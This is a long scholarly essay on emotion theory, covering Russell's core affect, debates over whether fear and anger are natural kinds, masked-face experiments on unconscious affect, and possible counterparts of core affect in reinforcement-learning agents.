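Russell thinks people can have an emotional episode without categorizing it, although categorizing it may influence how the episode continues. Barrett (2015), in *Ten Common Misconceptions about Psychological Construction Theories of Emotion*, argues that categorization helps to make the emotion. Barrett compares emotions to weeds. A plant becomes a weed only when people classify it as one, and a racing heart and a bad feeling likewise become fear only when someone uses the concept of fear to make sense of them. In Barrett's account, the brain does this automatically and partly in advance, by predicting what the body is about to feel, whereas in Russell's, affect changes first and people interpret it later. *Going Native. Emotion Science in the Twenty-First Century* takes Barrett to mean that there is no "rock-bottom, fact-of-the-matter level of emotions" beneath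 such descriptions. Russell agrees that fear is not an inner entity, but he thinks an event can resemble the script for fear whether or not anyone notices. Suppose a toddler with no concept of fear runs from a dog while nobody is watching. Russell can call this an episode of fear, but for Barrett it becomes fear only if the toddler or someone else perceives it as fear.

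## Fear and anger as folk categories rather than scientific kinds

Although Russell can call the toddler's flight from the dog fear, he doubts that it has anything deeper in common with every other case of fear. He concludes that fear is a folk category and not a natural kind. His argument has four premises:

1. Everyday emotion concepts have better and worse examples and no sharp borders.
2. They differ from one language to another.
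3. The events that each word covers share no mechanism unique to them.
4. A scientific kind needs more than a shared name.

The premises about mechanisms and names would be enough to establish the conclusion. The fuzzy borders of emotion categories and the differences between languages only give reasons to doubt that English emotion words refer to natural kinds.

Philosophers disagree about what members of a scientific kind must share beyond a name. On a strict view, they share an essence, as all gold atoms have 79 protons. Richard Boyd proposed a looser standard, on which members share a cluster of properties because some mechanism tends to keep those properties together, though no single property has to occur in every member. Biological species meet this standard even though their borders are often vague, so fear could meet it too if a suitable mechanism exists.

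### Better and worse examples of emotion

As a student, Russell was drawn to Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that things with a common name, such as games, may share only a family resemblance. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found ways to test this idea on everyday categories. People regard a German shepherd as a better example of a dog than a chihuahua, and they disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle. Russell told Scarantino that some people change their minds when researchers ask again.

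Beverly Fehr and Russell applied Rosch's methods to the word "emotion" in seven studies published in 1984. When they asked 200 people to list emotions, 152 wrote "happiness", 149 "anger" and 96 "fear". Other participants rated how good an example of emotion each state was. Better examples came to mind more easily, shared more features with other emotions, and could replace the word "emotion" in a sentence more naturally. The poorest examples were hard to distinguish from states that are not emotions.

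Russell adds that many textbook statements about emotion fit only the best examples. People agree that an emotion is a stirred-up state when they think of anger, but not when they think of regret or boredom.

Ratings of this kind do not prove that a concept lacks a definition. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although both are odd by a strict rule. Typical examples may help people recognize members of a category quickly even when something else determines membership. Fehr and Russell can answer that people are sure 447 is odd but unsure whether boredom is an emotion. Their studies are therefore good evidence that the everyday concept of emotion has no sharp border.

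These findings are weaker evidence about fear, although Fehr and Russell later found a similar structure in the concepts of love and anger. "Emotion" could be a loose label for several well-defined things. Russell quotes Arne Öhman, who thought that different emotion systems have different evolutionary histories and are better viewed as independent. His view is a reason to give up "emotion" as a scientific category, but it leaves open whether fear is one of the independent systems.

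### Emotion words in other languages

In 1991 Russell reviewed what anthropologists and linguists had written about emotion words around the world. Some languages have no word for "emotion". English has about 2,000 words for emotions, while an anthropologist counted eight in Chewong, a language of Malaysia. The Gidjingali of northern Australia use one word for what English speakers divide into fear and shame, and a word in Luganda, spoken in Uganda, covers both anger and sadness.

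Other languages have categories that English lacks. The Japanese word *amae* refers to a pleasant, childlike dependence on someone with authority. The Baining of Papua New Guinea use *awumbuk* for the sadness, tiredness and boredom that people feel after visitors leave. Russell also found many similarities between languages, but he told Scarantino that he saw no reason to give English words a privileged place in science.

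Reviews of this kind depend on how well each fieldworker understood the language. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, used a method for comparing thousands of languages. They looked for *colexification*, the use of one word for two concepts, assuming that speakers often regard such concepts as similar. Persian, for example, has one word for "grief" and "regret", while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one for "grief" and "anxiety".

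Researchers used a database of 2,474 languages to build a network of 24 emotion concepts for each of 20 language families. "Anxiety" was close to "fear" in the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia and southern China, but closer to "grief" and "regret" in the Austroasiatic languages. "Anger" was related to "envy" in one family and to "hate", "bad" and "proud" in another. Geographically closer families had somewhat more similar networks, as one would expect if people inherit and borrow emotion concepts.

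To measure agreement between two language families, the researchers compared how each family's network grouped the concepts into clusters. A score of 1 means identical clusters, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The average score was 0.09 for emotion and 0.35 for color. In *Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies*, Tjuka, Forkel and List (2024) repeated the comparison with more concepts and added words for body parts.

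| Concepts | Agreement in Jackson and colleagues | Agreement in Tjuka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Colors | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Body parts | – | 0.30 |

Emotion words again varied widely, but this time no more than color words did. Tjuka and colleagues suggest that the additional color concepts may explain the difference. The networks also contain few connections, which can lower the scores artificially. So the evidence that emotion concepts vary is fairly strong, but it is doubtful that they vary more than color concepts.

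Words for body parts also expose a gap in the argument from language. In the same study, 322 language varieties used one word for "foot" and "leg", but their speakers have the same bones as everyone else. A division can therefore exist in nature even if some languages do not name it. A basic emotion theorist can say that the Gidjingali have separate mechanisms for fear and shame but use one word for both. Russell can reply that anatomists can point to a joint between the foot and the leg, and he asks his opponents for evidence of separate emotions that is equally independent of words.

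Colexification also provides some support for Russell's two dimensions, valence and arousal. Jackson and colleagues tested which of six dimensions best predicted the clusters by removing each from a statistical model and measuring how much worse the model fit. On average, the fit worsened by about 324 points without valence and 209 without arousal, but by only 36 without the next best dimension, approach or avoidance. However, the concept ratings came from 200 online participants rather than speakers of each language. *Central emotions and hubs in a colexification network* (Fukuya, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2023) found that the concepts with the most important connections were "good", "want", "bad" and "love". Fear and anger were not among them, though very general words may have many connections simply because they are general.

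*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) reports evidence to the contrary. People in North America, Europe and Japan watched emotional videos and reported their experiences in English or Japanese. The researchers then correlated different cultures' reports about the same videos, adjusting for variation within each culture. The correlations exceeded 0.9 for "fear", "sadness" and several other categories, but were 0.74 for valence and about zero (−0.065) for arousal.

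If core affect is universal and fear is a local concept, viewers in the two cultures should agree more about arousal than about fear, not less. Russell can explain the agreement about fear, because viewers in both cultures recognize that a video shows something dangerous, and they can share a script for fear without sharing a mechanism. The weaker agreement about arousal is harder to explain. The English and Japanese questions may have differed in meaning, but then arousal is also difficult to translate, which is one of Russell's complaints about fear.

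### Real stars and arbitrary figures

Russell's comparison of emotions with constellations separates the question of whether the events people call fear happen from the question of whether those events form a scientifically useful group. Astronomers can explain the position and brightness of each star in the Big Dipper without a theory of constellations.

Russell has heard people call skeptics like him "anti-emotion theorists", but he can doubt that the cases we call "fear" form a single scientific kind without denying that a particular person, Alice, is afraid of a bear.

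Fever is a similar case. Physicians once classified fevers as diseases in their own right, but now regard fever as a sign that can accompany many diseases. This change doesn't imply that feverish patients are well. The word remains useful, since a parent who reports a fever gives the doctor important information. Knowing that Alice is afraid is also informative, because she probably believes that something bad may happen and wants to prevent it.

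The Big Dipper is less arbitrary than the comparison suggests. Five of its seven stars formed together and still travel through space as a group, while the other two just lie in the same direction from Earth. The everyday category of fear could likewise contain a group of episodes that share a mechanism, even if the category has fuzzy borders and some languages have no word for it. Researchers therefore have to look for the mechanism directly.

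### Bodily and facial signatures

Russell accepted in 2003 that fear would have to be treated as a natural kind if it had its own bodily pattern and facial signal. Such a signature would have to occur in most cases of fear and rarely in anything else. How closely the components of an episode rise and fall together is a separate question, because two responses could be strongly linked in every emotion.

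The best-known evidence for bodily signatures comes from a 1983 experiment by Paul Ekman, Robert Levenson and Wallace Friesen. Actors and scientists relived emotional memories or moved their facial muscles into particular expressions. Heart rate increased more in anger and fear than in disgust, and when people posed the expressions, their fingers became warmer in anger than in fear. This difference has a plausible evolutionary explanation, since blood might flow to the hands for fighting and to the legs for running.

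Later studies did not consistently find such patterns. A 2018 meta-analysis by Erika Siegel and colleagues combined 202 studies of the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, sweat glands and other organs. Emotions changed many bodily measures, but the patterns of change did not clearly distinguish anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness from one another. Responses also varied considerably among studies of the same emotion, and the differences in method that the researchers examined explained little of this variation.

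Defenders of signatures can reasonably object that averaging studies may hide a pattern. Researchers make people angry with methods ranging from film clips to insults, and some of these may produce only weak anger. But defenders who argue this concede that no pattern appears across the range of things researchers call anger. A signature might still exist in a narrower set of cases.

Facial expressions are not a reliable signature of each emotion either. In 2021, Juan Durán and José Miguel Fernández-Dols published a meta-analysis of studies that recorded people's faces during happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear or surprise. On average, the full predicted expression occurred in about 13 percent of cases, and a full or partial one in 23 percent. The link between emotion and predicted expression was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

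Ekman's most famous evidence concerned how people interpret faces. In the 1960s he and his colleagues found that members of the Fore, a relatively isolated people of Papua New Guinea, matched photographs of expressions to emotions much as Americans did. Russell used to teach this result and demonstrate the method with his students. They agreed on which emotion from a list a face showed, but when he replaced one word on the list, they agreed just as readily on a different emotion for the same face.

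Russell told Scarantino about later versions of this problem. Nicole Nelson, working in his laboratory, found that people who had to choose from a list agreed that an unfamiliar expression showed "pax", a word the researchers had invented. People judged a wrinkled nose to show disgust or anger, depending on which faces they had seen before it. In 2016 Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea usually interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping "fear" face as angry or threatening. These findings weaken the evidence for universal recognition, though they do not show that people interpret faces at random.

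### Brain signatures

Researchers first looked for one brain region per emotion. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Integrative Way for Studying Neural Basis of Basic Emotions With fMRI*, review studies that linked fear to the amygdala, disgust to the insula, sadness to the anterior cingulate cortex and anger to the orbitofrontal cortex. But other studies found that anger and surprise also activate the amygdala, and that the insula is no more active in disgust than in anger.

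Brain damage is a stricter test than scans because it can show whether a region is necessary. A disease destroyed both amygdalae of a woman known as S.M., who shows no fear of snakes, spiders or horror films. But in 2013, Justin Feinstein and colleagues had S.M. and two other patients with similar damage inhale air containing 35 percent carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three panicked. So the amygdala matters for some fears, but people can feel intense fear without it.

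More recent studies look for patterns of activity spread across the brain. In 2015, Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar reported training a computer program on brain scans of 32 people who watched films and listened to music. The program had to distinguish fear, anger, sadness, surprise, amusement, contentment and a neutral state in people whose scans it had not seen. It was right about 37 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent by chance. In a 2016 study, they and their colleagues looked for the same patterns in people at rest and found that the one for fear appeared more often in anxious people. Brain activity therefore differs between fear and anger in a fairly consistent way.

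Elizabeth Clark-Polner, Timothy Johnson and Lisa Feldman Barrett replied in 2017 that such a program can succeed even if there is no signature. The pattern it learns is a statistical summary of many cases and need not occur in any of them. Suppose that each of five signs occurs in 60 percent of fear episodes and 40 percent of anger episodes, independently of the others. A rule that classifies an episode as fear if it has at least three signs will be right 68 percent of the time, but only 8 percent of fear episodes will have all five. With 25 signs, a majority rule would be right about 85 percent of the time, and almost no episode would have all of them.

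Researchers also supply the categories to programs of this kind. Bahar Azari and colleagues therefore compared them in 2020 with programs that group data without labels. In brain scans, bodily measures and reports of experience, the groups found without labels did not correspond well to the emotion categories. This is only modest evidence that the emotion categories are not natural kinds, because such a program may sort cases by something that varies more than emotion, such as differences between people.

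A better test is whether a pattern of brain activity for one kind of fear predicts another. Yiyu Wang, Kragel and Ajay Satpute (2024) showed 21 people videos of heights, spiders and threatening social encounters and asked how afraid they were. Many small brain regions contained information about the level of fear, but nearly all of them did so differently depending on the situation. The sample was small, and the method could have missed a pattern spread over the whole brain. Still, Russell would expect this result if "fear" covers several things.

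### Circuits for rage and fear

Jaak Panksepp had stronger evidence than brain scans, because he and others could trigger emotional behavior by electrically stimulating the brain. He argued that all mammals inherit at least seven emotional systems deep in the brain, which he called SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC and PLAY. Weak stimulation along the FEAR system makes an animal freeze, and stronger stimulation makes it flee. Animals also learn to avoid places where they received the stimulation, which suggests it feels bad. People have reported terror when doctors stimulated similar sites.

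Modern methods can target particular cells. In 2011 Dayu Lin and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the hypothalamus of male mice, and the mice then attacked females and even an inflated glove. This stimulation produced an organized attack in situations that would not normally provoke one. If Alice has a similar circuit for escaping predators, part of her reaction to the bear may be a package with a single cause after all.

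Critics reply that these circuits produce behavior rather than emotions. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux calls them defensive survival circuits and reserves the word "fear" for a conscious experience. Cornelius Gross and Newton Canteras concluded in 2012 that rodents have partly separate circuits for responding to pain, predators and aggressive members of their own species. There may therefore be several fear circuits, none of which has much to do with fear of a fall in share prices.

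Panksepp wrote the names in capitals to mark them as technical terms, so he too was prescribing a scientific use rather than describing the everyday one. His evidence does little to support the folk category of fear, but it counts against explaining every episode with general processes alone. Russell allowed for exceptions when he told Scarantino that "most" emotional episodes do not come from dedicated neural modules.

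### Revised basic emotions

Ekman accepted that cases of fear differ. He described each basic emotion as a family, with a theme that evolution supplied and variations that come from learning and circumstances. Carroll Izard distinguished basic emotions, which appear early in life, from emotion schemas, in which a basic feeling combines with thoughts and memories. On his view, a worried investor has an inherited feeling of fear combined with learned beliefs about markets. The varied cases that Russell lists are therefore compatible with both theories.

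This defense does not determine which families exist. Gu and colleagues list the basic emotions proposed by ten theorists or teams. "Anger" appears on eight of the lists and "fear" on seven, but no emotion appears on all ten. They also report that Ekman's original six depended partly on which photographs were available. If a theorist may explain any unusual case as a variation on a theme, the theory needs an independent way to identify the theme.

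Scarantino, who had already recommended looking for categories narrower than fear, proposed a more radical revision with the philosopher Paul Griffiths in 2011. They thought basic emotion theorists were wrong to expect one mechanism for each English word. One narrower kind might be a basic form of fear that deals with sudden physical danger, and the rest of the folk category would need other explanations. Finding such a kind would be like finding the five related stars within the Big Dipper.

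An experiment by Dean Mobbs and colleagues (2007) suggests that a scientific kind might be narrower than fear. People in a scanner moved through a maze while a virtual predator chased them and could give them painful electric shocks. As the predator came closer, activity shifted from the front of the brain toward the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that also controls defensive behavior in other animals. Fear of a distant threat and fear of an immediate one may thus depend on partly different mechanisms.

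The revision would be circular if researchers counted only episodes with the full package as basic fear, because they would then always find the package in basic fear. To avoid this, they have to identify the cases in advance, for instance by how near and sudden the danger is, and then check whether those cases have a more consistent pattern of responses than other fears. A mechanism found only in some fears would still leave the folk category without a common marker, but it would refute the stronger claim that ordinary processes can explain every emotional episode.

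### Was core affect also found in words?

Critics can turn Russell's argument against him. If everyday language is a poor guide to the mind, the circumplex may describe only vocabulary, since he based it largely on how people sort and rate words.

Russell replies that core affect is no more linguistic than body temperature, since people use words only when they report it, and that scientists have to name everything they study. He adds that all known languages have ways to say "I feel good" and "I feel bad", while some lack exact equivalents for words such as "fear" and "anger".

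A basic emotion theorist can make the same reply about fear, which may also exist before anyone names it. If differences between languages cannot show that fear is not a natural kind, then the universality of "good" and "bad" cannot show that core affect is one, so Russell needs evidence that does not depend on vocabulary.

Some evidence of this kind exists, mostly for valence. For example, valence affects the startle reflex with both pictures and sounds, whatever their content. Russell also cites a review in which John Cacioppo and colleagues (2000) found that bodily and facial responses differ more clearly between positive and negative emotions than between specific emotions.

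Animals provide another source, since they cannot be repeating what they have learned from a language. In an experiment reported in 2025, Isaac Kauvar and colleagues puffed air at the eyes of mice and of hospital patients with electrodes in their brains. In both species, a brief burst of brain activity gave way to a slower response that outlasted the puff. Ketamine shortened the slower response and reduced signs of distress but left the reflexive blink intact. The slower response may reflect unpleasant core affect, though to establish this, researchers would have to find it after other kinds of unpleasant events.

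## Conscious and unconscious core affect

A mouse cannot report whether its slower response to a puff of air feels bad. Whether the response would have to feel bad to count as core affect depends on two words in Russell's definition. The neural state he calls core affect is "consciously accessible", which could mean at least three things:

1. People always feel their core affect.
2. People can always feel their core affect, but may not be paying attention to it.
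3. The same neural state can occur with no feeling at all, even in someone who looks for one.

### What Russell's wording supports

Some of Russell's remarks seem to rule out core affect that is not felt. In 2003 he wrote that the experience and the neural state are "two sides of the same coin" rather than separate events. He also assigned core affect to primary consciousness, the level of direct experience. If the feeling and the neural state are one event, a brain state without the feeling cannot be core affect.

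Most of Russell's wording is weaker, including his comparison of core affect with warmth and his remark that mild core affect stays in the background. In *Emotion in Human Consciousness Is Built on Core Affect* (2005), he described core affect as always accessible, even when it is not the focus of attention.

However, people can feel core affect without attending to it. Someone reading in an uncomfortable chair may feel slight discomfort the whole time without attending to it, or may feel nothing until a friend mentions the chair. Researchers can hardly tell these cases apart because they have to ask, and asking directs attention to the feeling. Russell cites a 1977 study by Michael Scheier and Charles Carver as evidence that attending to core affect intensifies it. The person's answer may therefore describe a feeling that the question strengthened or produced.

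Russell suggests that neutral core affect can vanish from consciousness. If so, and if a person always has core affect, then it sometimes continues without being felt. The person still has access to it, since anyone who checks can report feeling neither good nor bad.

Sleep is a harder case. Russell's arousal dimension starts at sleep, so even a dreamless sleeper has a position on it. But the sleeper presumably feels nothing and cannot check without waking, which would change the state. Russell could say that a dreamless sleeper has no core affect, but then core affect is not always present. He could define "accessible" to include what the sleeper would feel if awake, or he could accept that core affect is sometimes unfelt.

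In 2009 Russell wrote that core affect "underlies" feeling good or bad. This wording leaves more room for an unfelt state than the image of the coin does, because whatever underlies a feeling could in principle occur without it. But he did not argue for such a state. He later called the word "neurophysiological" a promissory note, because the neural basis of core affect was still unclear. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau say people are often aware of their core affect but need not be. They compare core affect to a barometer and people's reports of their feelings to its readings.

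On balance, Russell's texts support the view that people can always feel their core affect but may not be paying attention to it. This view would be false if people's core affect changed strongly and they could not feel the change, even when asked at the right moment.

### Hidden causes and hidden feelings

Russell accepts that people can be unaware of what changes their core affect. The people with a snake phobia who reacted to masked pictures knew that they felt bad but not why. Jennifer Monahan and colleagues showed people visual patterns too briefly for them to recognize. They reported in 2000 that people who repeatedly saw the same few patterns felt better afterward than people who saw different ones.

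These experiments cannot show that core affect itself was unconscious, because the researchers detected the change by asking people how they felt. In 2000, Ulf Dimberg and colleagues instead measured people's facial muscles and found that they responded to happy and angry faces the people had not consciously seen. Russell takes this activity as a sign of pleasure and displeasure, but people may have been imitating the faces, and muscle responses alone do not show whether someone felt anything. To demonstrate unconscious core affect, researchers need evidence both that a person is having an affective reaction and that the person does not feel it.

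### The masked-face drinking experiments

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, tried to provide both kinds of evidence. In their first experiment, 39 students rated their thirst and then judged whether faces on a screen were male or female. These faces had neutral expressions and stayed visible for 400 milliseconds. Just before each one, another face appeared for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for the students to recognize it. These hidden faces were neutral in the first eight trials, which provided a baseline. In the next eight, they were all happy, all neutral or all angry, depending on the student.

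The students then rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt, each on a scale from −5 to 5. They also poured themselves a lemon-lime drink and drank as much as they wanted, while the researchers secretly measured the amounts. Half did the ratings before the drink and half did them after. The table shows the statistical estimates for thirsty students (one standard deviation above the average for thirst).

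| Thirsty students | After angry faces | After neutral faces | After happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount poured | 37 ml | 58 ml | 79 ml |
| Amount drunk | 12 ml | 29 ml | 46 ml |
| Pleasantness of mood | 2.34 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| Arousal | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Thirsty students poured more than twice as much after happy faces as after angry ones and drank nearly four times as much. Their mood was slightly but not significantly worse after happy faces. The faces had no significant effect on students who were not thirsty. In a later test, students tried to pick which of two faces had just flashed on the screen. They were right 51.6 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

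In the second experiment, 29 students took a single sip of the drink and rated it. They also described their feelings in more detail, using 20 words such as "excited", "irritable" and "afraid". Students who rated the drink immediately after the hidden faces would pay an average of 37 cents for a can if the faces had been happy and 19 cents if they had been angry. Thirsty students wanted about another half cup of the drink after happy faces and another sip or two after angry ones. Their ratings of their feelings again did not differ significantly.

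Winkielman and colleagues concluded that the faces had caused affective reactions that people could not detect by introspection. In both experiments, though, the faces made no significant difference in a second round, when students who had seen happy faces saw angry ones and vice versa. The faces also never changed how delicious the students found the drink.

Winkielman, Berridge and Sher (2011), in *Emotion, Consciousness, and Social Behavior*, describe follow-up experiments. In one, people could keep a dollar or gamble it for an even chance of winning $2.50, and they gambled more often after masked happy faces than after masked angry ones. In another, the faces slightly changed people's startle reflex in the direction expected from a change in valence. Emotional words, unlike faces, did not affect how much people drank.

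### Did the faces change core affect?

The students may have had weak feelings that the ratings missed. Winkielman and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a change in mood is never conclusive, but they argue that a reaction that altered drinking this much was not weak.

The samples were too small to support this argument strongly. By a rough calculation, the data from the first experiment can't rule out that thirsty students' mood was up to about 0.7 points better after happy faces than after angry ones. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects that reach significance, as they apparently did in the early research on mood and life satisfaction. The true effect on drinking may therefore be smaller than reported, and a weak feeling might be enough to explain it.

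Timing is another problem. In the second experiment, the faces changed what students would pay only if they rated the drink before describing their mood. By the time these students described their mood, a brief feeling could have faded. Students who described their mood first reported no change, but the faces did not affect what they would pay either. So neither group showed both an effect on price and an unchanged mood at the moment of the effect. Winkielman and colleagues have to assume that both groups initially reacted to the faces in the same way, which is plausible but which they could not observe.

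Even if the students felt nothing, the faces may have changed the perceived affective quality of the drink instead of the students' core affect. Winkielman and colleagues come close to this interpretation when they propose that the faces altered the drink's *incentive value*, or how strongly it attracted the students. However, if the students had perceived the drink as more pleasant, one would expect them to rate it as more delicious, and they did not.

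Gerald Clore and Stanley Colcombe suggested in 2003 that such faces may activate ideas instead of affect. A hidden smile might bring the idea "good" to mind, which people then apply to whatever they judge next. Winkielman and colleagues reply that, if so, students who rated their mood first should have rated it as better, and ratings of the drink's taste should also have changed. They add that the idea-based explanation does not account for why thirst, but not hunger, strengthened the effect.

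This answers the simplest version of the objection well, but the taste results are also hard to explain in terms of core affect. If the students' core affect had become more pleasant, mood congruency would predict more favorable judgments in general, including of taste. The startle results are better evidence of a general change, because the reflex does not depend on judging anything.

The results fit more closely with a distinction from Kent Berridge's own research on animals, between "liking", the pleasure reaction to a reward, and "wanting", the attraction that draws an animal toward it. After being shown happy faces, thirsty students drank more, asked for more and would pay more, but they did not enjoy the taste more. This looks like an unfelt change in wanting. It is weaker evidence of an unfelt change in pleasure, which, unlike wanting, is part of core affect.

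### Unconscious "liking"

In *What is an unconscious emotion*, Berridge and Winkielman (2003) nevertheless argue that "liking" itself can be unconscious. They put the word in quotation marks to mean a positive reaction that a person may or may not feel. The evidence for this view includes reactions to taste as well as the research on masked faces.

Some babies are born with a brainstem but no cortex and little of the rest of the forebrain. Jacob Steiner reported in 1973 that these babies still smile and suck their lips when they taste sugar, and gape and wrinkle their noses at bitter tastes. Apes, monkeys and rats share parts of these reactions.

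Researchers can change the reactions in rats by acting on specific brain areas. When they inject certain drugs into the parabrachial nucleus, part of the brainstem, rats lick their lips more in response to sugar. If researchers destroy the ventral pallidum, a structure deep in the forebrain, rats gape and shake their heads even at foods they would normally like. Winkielman and colleagues infer that the brain can produce basic affective reactions without the mechanisms that produce conscious feelings.

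This inference is uncertain because it assumes that the babies lack those mechanisms. Jaak Panksepp, who mapped emotional systems deep in the mammalian brain, would have questioned that assumption. In *Affective consciousness* (2005), he located the foundation of emotional feelings in the brain systems that produce instinctive emotional behavior. Like Russell, he treated feeling and brain activity as two aspects of one thing. The babies' expressions alone cannot show whether they enjoyed the sugar, as Panksepp's view allows, or smiled by reflex without any affect.

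Winkielman and colleagues exclude reflexes by calling a reaction affective only if the organism assesses something as good or bad and then enters a temporary state that coordinates several systems, such as perception, hormones, the heart and the muscles. By this standard, the babies' expressions are incomplete evidence, because a facial movement is only one kind of response.

A patient whom Fred Plum and colleagues described in 1998 comes closer to meeting the standard. The man was in a vegetative state and showed no clear signs of awareness. Whenever someone made a loud noise or tried to feed or bathe him, he clenched his teeth, stiffened, flushed and made a sound like a scream of rage, and his blood pressure rose. This looks like a coordinated state. But doctors rely largely on behavior to judge whether such patients are aware, and in anyone else we would take the same behavior as a sign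 of distress.

Damage to the amygdala impairs learned fear responses and some changes in the startle reflex. Yet Adam Anderson and Elizabeth Phelps found in 2002 that patients with this damage reported positive and negative feelings about as often and as strongly as other people did. Some affective responses therefore seem to depend on different parts of the brain from those that produce feelings. This makes it more plausible that an affective response could occur without a feeling, but it does not show that such a response would be core affect.

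### Is an unfelt feeling a contradiction?

In a 1994 chapter titled "Why Emotions Are Never Unconscious", Clore argued that feeling is essential to emotion and that people cannot have a feeling without feeling it. He is right about "feeling" in the ordinary sense. But Russell's definition of core affect also refers to a neural state, and there is no contradiction in a neural state that nobody feels. Some of Barrett's collaborators accept something close to this. Anderson, Siegel and colleagues (2012) write that affect plays an important role in how people experience the world, even when they are largely unaware that it has changed.

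In 2017, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown argued that a mental state becomes conscious only when the brain forms a further representation of it. In their theory, circuits below the cortex supply unconscious ingredients, and cortical networks that also serve perception and thought combine these with knowledge about oneself to produce a feeling such as fear.

Applied to core affect, this theory implies that any combination of valence and arousal could occur without being felt, because feeling it requires a further representation. This is compatible with Russell's word "nonreflective", since people do not normally notice or think about that representation. It is harder to reconcile with his coin metaphor, since the neural state and the feeling would no longer be the same event.

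In a 2016 review, Ryan Smith and Richard Lane described several ways an emotional reaction might remain unconscious. The brain may not represent the reaction clearly enough, for example, or the person may be motivated to keep it out of mind. A person may also notice a bodily change without recognizing it as emotional. In Russell's terms, the person in this last case may lack only an emotional meta-experience, because someone who mistakes grief for illness can still feel terrible. Core affect would be unconscious only if that feeling were absent too.

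Marchetti (2026), in *Conscious experience and emotion*, treats core affect as one component of emotion and holds that it, like other information, becomes conscious to the extent that attention processes it. Marchetti discusses someone in bed who hears a window break and listens intently for a burglar. When the noise turns out to be the cat, the person notices a racing heart and strained breathing and realizes that they were afraid all along. Attention to the noise had kept them from feeling the fear.

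Marchetti thinks instead that the students in the drinking experiments did feel something but could not reflect on it or report it. That would preserve the claim that people always feel their core affect. But Winkielman and colleagues asked some of the students how they felt right after the faces appeared, which should have directed their attention to any feeling. If people can have feelings that they cannot report even then, no report could ever show that a feeling was absent.

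To test this account, researchers would need a measure of attention that does not depend on what people say they feel. Winkielman and colleagues suggest ways to improve these reports, such as training people in introspection or letting them express feelings without words. If trained people noticed a change in mood after the masked faces, the students had probably missed a real feeling.

### Role or feel

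Researchers who disagree about these cases may be using different definitions of core affect. It can be defined by its role, as whatever state combines the many influences on a person into a degree of valence and arousal, and biases memory, judgment and action accordingly. Russell leans toward this definition when he says that self-report is no more defining than any other indicator, partly because babies and animals cannot report anything. This definition implies that core affect can occur without feeling, perhaps even in a machine.

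This definition is useful only if the role is specific. If the role is just to draw an organism toward some things and away from others, an unfelt change in wanting is a change in core affect, and the distinction between pleasure and reward disappears. If the role includes broad effects on memory, judgment and reflexes, the effects of the masked faces match only part of it, since the faces affected drinking, gambling and the startle reflex but not judgments of taste.

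The alternative is to define core affect by how it feels. On this definition, the thirsty students either had a feeling they failed to report or had no change in core affect, and a dreamless sleeper has no core affect at all. This fits how Russell introduces the concept, by pointing to the simple experience of feeling good or bad. *Affective Representation and Affective Attitudes* argues that a shared neural state such as core affect cannot fully explain why affective states belong together, and that philosophers also need an explanation at the level of experience.

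Defining core affect by how it feels makes it harder to study in animals. Suppose a brain state in mice changes learning, attention and the startle reflex exactly as displeasure does in people. Researchers could not call it core affect until they knew it felt bad to the mice. They would also need another name for the same state in a person who did not feel it.

Russell could combine the two definitions by saying that core affect is the brain state that people normally feel as pleasant or unpleasant, with some degree of arousal. People would then identify the state by how it normally feels, even if it sometimes occurs without being felt, just as they first recognized water by its look and taste and later learned its chemical composition. This fits the phrase "consciously accessible" if "accessible" describes what normally happens. But it relies on the promissory note in his definition. Until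 researchers can recognize that brain state without asking people how they feel, they cannot tell whether it occurred in the thirsty students who saw the happy faces.

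## Possible counterparts of core affect in reinforcement-learning and homeostatic agents

If core affect is defined by its role, researchers could look for it in a machine without asking how the machine feels. Most of the candidates come from *reinforcement learning*, a branch of computer science in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*, which its designers have chosen as a measure of success. The agent learns the *value* of each situation, which is the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards usually counting for less. The *prediction error*, δ, is the difference between what the agent gets and what it expected. For a choice with a single outcome, where *r* is the reward and *v* the expected value:

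δ = r − v

The agent then moves its expectation part of the way toward the outcome. If it expected 6 and received 10, the error is 4, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the expectation rises to 6.4. In a task with several steps, the formula also includes the value of the next situation, *v*′, multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

δ = r + γv′ − v

### Why a reward signal is not enough

The sign of a reward cannot separate pleasant from unpleasant, because rewards have no natural zero. In a task that never ends, designers can add 100 to every reward. This changes the worst reward from −1 to 99 but leaves the best strategy the same.

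Prediction errors have a meaningful zero, since they are positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. But each error concerns one outcome and lasts only one step. It is also zero for any pleasure the agent fully expected. Learned values last longer, but each is about a particular situation or action. They are closer to perceived affective quality than to core affect, because they estimate how much reward something will bring.

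A counterpart of core affect would have to outlast the event that changed it and influence how the agent deals with other things, and a single reward or error does neither.

### Mood as a running average of surprises

Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, proposed a model with a variable that does both. It keeps a running average of recent prediction errors, *h*, and converts it into a mood, *m*, between −1 and 1. Mood then changes how large the next reward seems:

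perceived reward = r × f^m

δ = perceived reward − v

v ← v + η_v × δ

h ← h + η_h × (δ − h)

m = tanh(h)

The arrow means "becomes", and the two η's are learning rates. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The constant *f* sets how strongly mood affects perceived reward. If *f* is 1, mood has no effect. If *f* is 1.2, the best possible mood makes a reward seem 20 percent larger and the worst makes it seem about 17 percent smaller.

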